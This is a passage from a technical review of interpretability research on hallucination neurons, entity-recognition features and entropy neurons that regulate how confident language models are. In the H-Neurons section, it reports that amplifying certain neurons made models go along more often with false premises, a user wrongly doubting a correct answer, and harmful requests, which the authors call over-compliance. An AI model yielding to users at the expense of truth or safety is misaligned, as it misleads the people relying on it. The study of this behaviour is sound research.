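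Suppose a probe has a single weight $w$, its best value without a penalty is $a$, and the misfit is $(w-a)^2/2$. An L1 penalty $\lambda |w|$ moves the weight towards zero by $\lambda$, or sets it to zero if $a$ is within $\lambda$ of zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, weights of 2 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0, whereas the squared penalty $\lambda w^2$ would make them 1 and 0.15. In a probe with thousands of inputs, the L1 penalty sets most weights to zero, and the neurons that keep a nonzero weight form the selected set.

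*Semantic Entropy Neurons* (Han, Kossen and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2024) applied this penalty to probes that predict semantic entropy from hidden states. A very small set of hidden-state neurons predicted semantic entropy as well as the full probe did, and intervening on those neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's output. The abstract doesn't give the number of neurons or the size of the change. The size matters because crude damage to a network can also make its answers vary more. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) describes a different group with a similar name, entropy neurons, which rescale the logits.

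### Neurons associated with false answers

The most detailed claim of this kind links MLP neurons to wrong answers rather than to semantic entropy. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each model each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the answer tokens in each response.

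For every MLP neuron they computed how large its contribution was relative to the output of its whole layer, a measure called CETT. With $m_j$ for a neuron's activation and $w_j$ for its output vector, as before,

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert m_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i m_i w_i \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then trained an L1 classifier to output 1 for the answer tokens of wrong responses and 0 for everything else, including the answer tokens of right responses. These labels keep the classifier from selecting neurons that respond to answers in general. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons", where H stands for hallucination, a plausible but false output.

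The sets contain between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand MLP neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, that is about 35 of the 348,160 neurons. The table shows how often classifiers built on these sets correctly labelled single new answers as true or false, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. The last column covers questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

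| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
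| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons outperform a handful of random neurons in every comparison except the one on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B. They also transfer from trivia to biomedicine. But outperforming random neurons shows only that the selected neurons are better than average, and the rest of the network may contain the same information.

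Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers unchanged to the six base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still separated true from false answers better than guessing in all six. The neurons' weights had changed less than most during the later training, so whatever signal these neurons carry seems to come from pre-training.

To test the neurons' effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 as the model ran. A factor of 0 silences a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 triples its contribution. They then measured how often the model went along with a question built on a false premise (for example, about a cat's feathers), a passage containing false information, a user who wrongly doubted a correct answer, and a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four tests. The average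 slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of $\alpha$ in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, yielding to a doubtful user first increased and then fell.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If they are right, the neurons reflect a readiness to answer more than they reflect an estimate of whether the answer is correct. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the intervention provides no direct evidence about such errors.

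Suppressing the neurons could also make a model less helpful. In the test with false passages, for instance, following the supplied text counts as a fault, but a user who supplies a document usually wants the model to follow it. Gao and colleagues warn that simply scaling the neurons' activations is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful. They limited the damage by choosing the strength of the L1 penalty partly on how well the model still answered trivia with the neurons suppressed, but they did not measure the effect on general helpfulness.

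### Why different neurons can do the same job

An L1 penalty is known to make the selection of inputs somewhat arbitrary when they are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. The probe's output then depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$. If that sum has to be 1, the L1 penalty is $\lambda$ whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or a half each. A squared penalty is lowest when each weight is a half, so it keeps both neurons. Real neurons are never perfectly correlated, but when two are strongly correlated, which one an L1 probe keeps depends on small, chance details of the training data.

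Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened with H-Neurons. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with slightly different labels. Detection still worked. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions, although four neurons gave only 0.63 on questions from web searches.

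The choice of neurons was much less stable. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between two sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For two sets of ten, 0.45 means that about six neurons are the same. The top-ranked neurons in a probe with a squared penalty included between none and a quarter of those the L1 probe selected.

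The selected neurons also differed between datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. Even so, the trivia probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both kinds of question in Gemma and again in MedGemma, which makes it a good candidate for closer study.

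The causal results are weaker than the detection results. Suppressing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but random suppression produced more than half of the drop. If the trivia neurons mainly produced false answers, suppressing them should also have raised accuracy rather than lowered it. The scoring counted refusals as errors, so part of the drop may come from the model declining more often.

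Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, measured how many neurons a probe needs to separate right from wrong answers. They used medical questions and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and read MLP activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. Neurons chosen for how well each separated right from wrong answers on its own beat random ones only in small sets, mainly below about 50. With around 300 neurons, the two kinds of set did equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, while the whole layer gave 0.815. The whole-layer probe probably overfits, because it fits many more weights to the same data.

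These results fit with those of Gao and colleagues, whose set for Gemma-3-4B is in the range where selection still helps. A simple calculation shows why large random sets catch up. Suppose that wrong answers shift each neuron's average activation by only $s = 0.1$ standard deviations, and that the neurons vary independently. If a probe adds up $k$ neurons, the shift grows in proportion to $k$ but the noise only to $\sqrt{k}$, so the separation becomes

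$$\frac{k s}{\sqrt{k}} = s\sqrt{k}$$

standard deviations. One such neuron is nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.53 if activations are normally distributed. Twenty-five of them give 0.64 and 400 give 0.92. Real neurons are correlated, so the gain levels off sooner, but no neuron in this example is special and a probe still works well.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on hidden states to tell factual from hallucinated text in three models of about 7 billion parameters. The full probe reached an AUROC of 0.952. A probe using about 200 selected coordinates (neurons), some 5% of the hidden state, retained 98.3% of that score, and one using 100 random coordinates reached 0.840. Only four of the top 20 coordinates stayed the same across repeated splits of the data.

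Lee and colleagues argue that the signal is mostly one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Projection onto that direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduced detection to 0.499. The second result doesn't rule out other differences between the groups, because the best-fitting logistic regression has all its weights at zero whenever two groups have the same average in the training data. Still, a single direction with small components along thousands of coordinates would explain why so many different subsets work.

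### Controlling a model through a few neurons

A signal that many neurons share is easy to read but may be hard to change, because silencing some of them leaves the others in place. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in 16 combinations of model and dataset. They tested altering the neurons with the highest CETT scores and steering along two directions in activation space, including the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. None of these methods reliably controlled hallucination, and altering the chosen neurons was not meaningfully better than altering random ones.

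Amplifying one of two correlated MLP neurons may also affect the model quite differently from amplifying the other, even if a probe can use either, because neurons that are active at the same time can have different output vectors. Selecting neurons only by their activations, or by the size of their contributions as CETT does, does not account for this.

The failure may partly reflect how researchers change the neurons. Scaling all of them by the same factor assumes that their effects point the same way and roughly add up. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, tested this assumption on tasks such as translating a word from English to French. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, so they are neither MLP neurons nor hidden-state neurons. For each one they estimated the effect of adding an amount $\delta$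 to its activation $a$ from the gradient:

$$\text{change in the right answer's logit} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\delta$$

They then made the change in Llama 3.2 3B and measured the result. Changing some of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit instead lowered the logit of the right answer. The effects of single neurons were nonlinear in $\delta$, and the best setting for one neuron depended on the setting of another in a different layer.

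Their method therefore repeatedly adjusts which neurons to change and how strongly to change each one, measuring the combined effect each time. On six tasks where the answer does not appear in the prompt, Llama 3.2 scored 2% without examples or intervention. Changing 64 neurons with one common scaling factor raised this to 66%, and the repeated adjustment raised it to 89%. For many tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were enough.

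None of the tasks involved uncertainty, and switching on a task is different from making a model more truthful, because adjusting neurons can prompt a model to translate a common word it already knows but can't supply a fact it never learned. Still, these results mean that a failed experiment with uniform scaling doesn't rule out control by a small, well-tuned set of neurons. They also show that a small set can be enough to change behaviour even when some of the relevant information is elsewhere in the model.

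### Features for known and unknown names

Single neurons are also limited as explanations because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. In sparse probing work summarised by MATS, a research fellowship, researchers looked for more than 100 properties in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many of these properties with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property of the context.

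A sparse autoencoder offers a different unit. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a hidden state $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero activations $a_j$. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and people can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. A feature's direction usually involves a large share of the hidden state's coordinates. The same signal can therefore be sparse in features but distributed across neurons, so researchers disagree about "a few units" partly because they count different units.

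Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used such features to study how Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters treat names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active at the last token and subtracting the same share for known names. They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, then reversed the subtraction to pick one for known names.

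The two resulting features generalize across types of names, such as players and films. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the other on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated real names from made-up ones were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and of the question. With the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. With the known-name feature, it declined less often in three of the four categories. For example, when asked for Wilson Brown's birth date, the model originally responded that it lacked the information, but with the known-name feature it gave a date in August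 1994. Steering with the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer where LeBron James was born, a question it had answered correctly before steering.

Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights also greatly reduced refusals. This result is important because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, and a change that large could push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Steering with random features is another check on this possibility. Effects in the 9-billion-parameter model were similar but weaker.

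The features act partly through attention. In later layers, certain attention heads normally copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known-name feature increased it. The features therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact as well as whether it declines. They only slightly changed the model's yes-or-no answer when it was asked whether it was sure it knew the entity.

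Names are only a proxy for uncertainty about an answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict mistakes when a model answers. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature predicted mistakes about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause investigators have not established. This single feature has a plausible meaning, but it is a weaker detector than many of the full probes described earlier.

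### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers used a dictionary of 30 million features, trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs, to trace which features increased or reduced the activity of others on a given prompt.

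When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a model that did not recognise the name apologised that it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features active in almost any conversation with the assistant activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with him activated "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model answer with words such as "Underspecified".

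The account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

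Such a mechanism can produce a false answer. In one of their examples, the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them enough made the model decline to answer. Apparently, the name was familiar enough to activate these features, although the model had not learned the fact it needed. A feature that tracks familiarity is of little help with this kind of error, since the person's name appears often in the training data.

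## Neurons in the last layer that raise or lower the entropy of predictions

Entropy neurons are neurons in the last layer of a language model that affect how evenly it spreads probability over next tokens, but rarely change which token is most likely. They are MLP neurons, unlike the "semantic entropy neurons" described earlier, which are hidden-state neurons.

Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in 2023 in GPT-2, a family of small models from OpenAI. The neurons had unusually large output vectors that hardly affected the logits. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the entropy of the next-token distribution more than raising those of other neurons.

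Stolfo and colleagues found that the large output vectors of these neurons affect predictions indirectly, through the normalisation step that follows the last layer. This would explain why the vectors stay large even though training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they improve the model's predictions.

### How an entropy neuron flattens a prediction

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues analysed it with a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. The factor is close to zero for about a dozen directions. A vector along these directions has almost no direct effect on the logits, so they form an effective null space.

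The fraction of a neuron's output vector $w_i$ that lies in the null space is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions the matrix stretches least: 12 of 768 in GPT-2 Small, and 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B. The fraction is 0 for a vector entirely outside the null space and 1 for a vector entirely inside it. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small add almost exclusively to the null space.

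The normalisation step, called LayerNorm, works on one hidden state $h$ at a time:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates of $h$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that stay fixed after training, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. When an entropy neuron adds a large vector in the null space of the unembedding matrix, $\sigma$ grows, so LayerNorm divides the whole hidden state by a larger number. The added vector has no direct effect on the logits, but the division makes them all smaller by the same factor.

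Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let $c = h - \mu$ be the centred hidden state, and suppose the neuron adds a vector $n$ that is perpendicular to $c$ and has a mean of zero. The length of the centred state grows from $\lVert c \rVert$ to $\sqrt{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}$. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and $\beta$, the logits change from $z$ to

$$z' = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert n \rVert^2 / \lVert c \rVert^2}}$$

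Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0. Halving the logits, which reverses the doubling in the earlier softmax example, changes the probabilities from about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same token remains the most likely, but the entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). To halve the logits, the neuron must double the length of the centred state, so $n$ must be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, times as long as $c$.

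A perpendicular vector $n$ that is a tenth as long as $c$ shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, which helps explain why the entropy neurons in GPT-2 have such large output vectors. If the hidden state already has a component in the null space, a neuron can instead cancel part of it and make the prediction sharper. Suppose the hidden state has a component of length 4 in the null space and one of length 3 outside it, for a total length of 5. Reducing the null-space component to 2 shortens the total to 3.6 and makes the logits 39% larger.

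Real entropy neurons do not scale all logits by exactly the same factor. The null space still affects the logits slightly, and $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to each logit that does not shrink with the rest. An entropy neuron can therefore occasionally change which token is most likely.

### Testing the route through LayerNorm

To find candidate neurons, Stolfo and colleagues measured how differently each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small pushes the logits of different tokens:

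$$\text{LogitVar}(w_i) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w_i}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert w_i \rVert}\right)$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a neuron that adds the same amount to every logit has no direct effect on the probabilities. The researchers picked six neurons that have large output vectors but add nearly the same amount to every logit.

They then ablated neurons one at a time, replacing the activation $m_i$ with its average $\bar{m}_i$. This changes the last hidden state from $h$ to $h^{(-i)} = h + (\bar{m}_i - m_i)\,w_i$. The total effect of a neuron is the average absolute change in the loss $L$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

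$$\text{TE}_i = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h)\big) - L\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h^{(-i)})\big)\Big|$$

The direct effect $\text{DE}_i$ is the same quantity with LayerNorm's denominator held at its value before the ablation. This blocks the route through LayerNorm, so $1 - \text{DE}_i/\text{TE}_i$ is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on LayerNorm. For example, if a neuron has a total effect of 0.010 and a direct effect of 0.002, 80% of its effect depends on LayerNorm.

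On 25,600 tokens of web text, total and direct effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total. The share was about 80% for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% for those of Pythia and Gemma 2B. In the latter models, most of the neurons' effect therefore comes from something other than rescaling. (LLaMA uses RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean, but the rescaling works in the same way.)

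Differences in training may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained with and without dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. The version with dropout had a more distinct null space, which would make it easier for entropy neurons to work.

If entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm, removing it should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's changing denominator with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning GPT-2 models to adapt. Ablating any of three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

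The model without LayerNorm was also more overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its expected calibration error on next tokens was 0.034 instead of about 0.019. The loss of the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. Baroni and colleagues suspect that attention heads and MLPs also work less well when the size of the hidden states varies. The entropy neurons also became weaker in a control model that they fine-tuned without removing LayerNorm, so the fine-tuning itself may have contributed.

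Features from a sparse autoencoder can affect entropy in the same way. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that only 0.4% of the features from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B were clearly aligned with the null space. Ablating some of these changed the entropy much more than ablating random features did, and the change was smaller when the researchers froze the scale of the normalisation. The activation of one pair of features, which point in nearly opposite directions, closely tracked the entropy of the model's output. Other features in the null space had a negligible effect on entropy, so being in the null space does not by itself show that a component regulates entropy.

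### When a flatter prediction helps

Flattening a prediction raises the loss a little when the model is right and can lower it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. In the example with logits 4, 2 and 0, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is correct. If these were the only two possibilities, halving would reduce the average loss whenever the third token was correct more than 13% of the time.

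Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off for one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in the last of its 12 layers (written 11.2378 because they count layers from zero). They clipped the neuron's activation, lowering it to its average whenever it was higher. In one passage of web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy". The neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same trade-off.

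Any flattening of predictions would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the neurons respond to likely mistakes. Baroni and colleagues' ablations in GPT-2 Medium are better evidence. Replacing an activation with its average keeps the neuron's typical effect and removes only the variation from one token to the next. This made predictions worse, so the variation must have been useful to the original model.

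### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less certain by moving its prediction towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a reasonable guess when the context helps little. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with this effect in Pythia 410M. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it.

Let $f_t$ be the share of token $t$ in that text. The researchers took the logarithms of these shares and subtracted their mean, which gives a direction $v$ in the space of logits:

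$$v_t = \log f_t - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{s} \log f_s$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron that adds $c$ times this vector to the logits changes each probability $p_t$ to

$$p'_t \propto p_t\, f_t^{\,c}$$

If $c$ is positive, common tokens become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose one token is 5,000 times as common as another. With $c = 0.1$, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $5000^{0.1}$, or about 2.3. A negative $c$ has the opposite effect. Because such a neuron changes some logits more than others, it can change the most likely token much more easily than a neuron that only rescales the logits.

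The distance between the model's prediction and the token frequencies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_t f_t \log\frac{f_t}{p_t}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. In Pythia 410M, the distance tended to be smaller where entropy was higher, so the model's less certain predictions were closer to the token frequencies.

To identify the neurons, the researchers ablated each one twice, once normally and once with the logits' component along $v$ held constant. A large difference between the two effects means the neuron works mainly through token frequency. They found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, and called them token frequency neurons. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, roughly 60% of the strongest neurons' effect came through this direction. Entropy neurons also change how far predictions are from the token frequencies, and in GPT-2 Small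 they changed it more than the token frequency neurons did.

When the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M rises, the prediction moves closer to the token frequencies and becomes less certain, even though the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their actual frequency. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of a text and a model gives it a probability of 20%, lowering that probability brings it closer to the frequency.

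### Repeated text in GPT-2 Small

Attention heads called induction heads help a model continue repeated text, such as a person's name that appears several times in an article. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token.

To study how entropy neurons behave when text repeats, Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens from web text and repeated each one to make a 200-token sequence. (An appendix to their paper gives the number of sequences as 500.) GPT-2 Small had much lower loss and entropy on the second copy because it could predict most tokens from the first. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably.

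The researchers then clipped one neuron at a time during the second copy, capping its activation at its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less certain while it copied with high confidence. The entropy was already low, so even a 70% cut was a small absolute change. Clipping some other entropy neurons, such as 11.584, slightly increased the entropy, so they had been making the model more certain.

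The effect was weaker for repeats in natural text. In 1,000 passages of web text that contained a repeated six-token string, clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat and also increased entropy. This makes sense because a short match is weak evidence of a repeat. A text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may continue with a different name the next time "Mr." appears.

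Neuron 11.2378 depends on induction heads. The researchers disabled individual heads by making them attend only to the first token of the sequence, as many heads do when inactive. Disabling one induction head in layer 5 lowered the neuron's average activation on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Also disabling two other induction heads brought it close to its level on the first copy. Disabling other heads in layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

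Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether the neuron responds to the particular token being copied or to copying in general. They replaced the layer 5 head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes information about individual tokens. The neuron's activation only fell from about 9 to about 8, so most of it seems to depend on a general signal that the text is repeating. But adding the same average output during the first copy did not activate the neuron much, so the signal from the induction heads is not enough on its own. Most of the influence seems to pass through later MLPs and at least one later attention head, and the researchers did not trace that part of the path.

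### Entropy neurons and copying from the prompt

If entropy neurons counteract the confidence that comes from copying, they might also affect whether a model copies a false statement. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" as it learned in training, or give another answer.

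They ablated a small set of entropy neurons in each of five models, 12 in Phi-1.5, for example. The table shows how often the source of the answer changed overall, and how many of the model's learned or other answers changed to answers copied from the prompt. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random, equally sized sets of neurons.

| Model | All answers that changed source | Other answers that became copies | Learned answers that became copies |
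|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but their results are weak evidence that these neurons settle conflicts between what a model has learned and what the prompt states. In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating entropy neurons caused a larger overall change than ablating about 98% or 99% of the random sets of neurons. But at most 1% of answers changed source in any model, and the changes did not follow one pattern. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons turned fewer learned answers into copies than ablating random neurons did.

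The small numbers are expected if the neurons act through LayerNorm, because the models always gave their most likely token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is. Any switch must come from the neurons' other effects. But when the researchers used larger interventions, fixing the neurons' activations at up to three standard deviations above the mean, 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers changed source. A change that extreme may reflect damage to the model more than the neurons' normal role.

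In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that add mostly to the null space have smaller output vectors than other neurons, not larger ones as in the original description. Tighidet and colleagues therefore selected neurons by their LogitVar and null-space fraction alone. Studies that use the same name for these neurons may concern somewhat different sets of them.

### Differences between base and post-trained models

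Post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions, often changes how confident the model is in its tokens. Entropy neurons are a likely cause, since a change in them could make every prediction sharper or flatter. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such a change in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version of a model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output vectors and chose the ten with the lowest LogitVar.

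Between 8 and 10 of these neurons were the same before and after post-training. A measure that combines the size of the neurons' output vectors with their LogitVar changed by only about 2% in Llama-2-7B and less than 1% in the other models. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study compared only the neurons' weights. Post-training could change the neurons' activations by altering earlier layers, without changing the neurons' output vectors. For example, if an entropy neuron became half as active after post-training, predictions would generally become sharper even though its weights were the same. Measuring activations on the same text before and after post-training, and ablating the neurons in both versions of the model, would test this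 directly. The study does make it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons.

### Why next-token entropy is not confidence in a claim

Stolfo and colleagues describe entropy as a rough proxy for confidence, and they studied next-token prediction rather than answers to questions. A model's uncertainty about the next token can differ widely from its uncertainty about an answer, partly because it can word the same claim in many ways. Also, once a model has written the first part of a long name, it usually predicts the rest with very low entropy, even if the name is wrong.

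Repetition shows even more clearly that low entropy in next-token predictions differs from confidence that a claim is true. GPT-2 Small's entropy fell sharply when a passage appeared for the second time, but a second copy provides no new evidence for its claims. Repeating a false statement in the prompt makes it easier to predict, just as repeating a true one does.

Entropy can also be too high when a model answers correctly. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions using supplied documents. Ablating five induction heads made correct answers less likely and raised entropy, so these heads normally make the model more certain of such answers. But ablating the heads also reduced the activity of entropy neurons, and ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers. The researchers argue that correct answers taken from a document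 can therefore look uncertain.

They corrected for this by multiplying entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On questions answered from web documents, the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers rose from 0.65 to 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 for Llama-2-13B. On news summaries, it stayed at 0.60 for Llama-2-7B. The inactivity of the induction heads alone had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four tests, so the improvement may come mainly from combining two signals, and it doesn't show how much entropy neurons distort the original score.

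Entropy neurons are also poorly suited to changing the confidence a model states. Suppose a model is about to write its confidence as a number, and the logits are 4 for "95", 2 for "80" and 0 for "60". Halving the logits leaves "95" the most likely. If the model samples its answer, the average stated confidence falls only from about 93% to 88%. If the logits for "95" and "60" were swapped, halving all three would raise the average from about 63% to 68%. To make a model consistently state lower confidence, some part of the network has to raise the logits for low numbers relative to those for high ones.

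## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model has to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct before it can write "85%" or "almost certain". Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare two hypotheses about when it makes this estimate. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes nothing specifically about confidence until the prompt asks for a rating, then works one out from the question and the answer. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the model forms an estimate as it produces the answer, stores it in the hidden state of a nearby token, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

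Researchers can distinguish confidence a model computes while answering from confidence it computes when asked, because each token in a transformer attends only to earlier tokens. If the request for confidence comes after the answer, the hidden states at the answer can't depend on that request. Any signal in those states that affects the stated confidence must have formed without the request.

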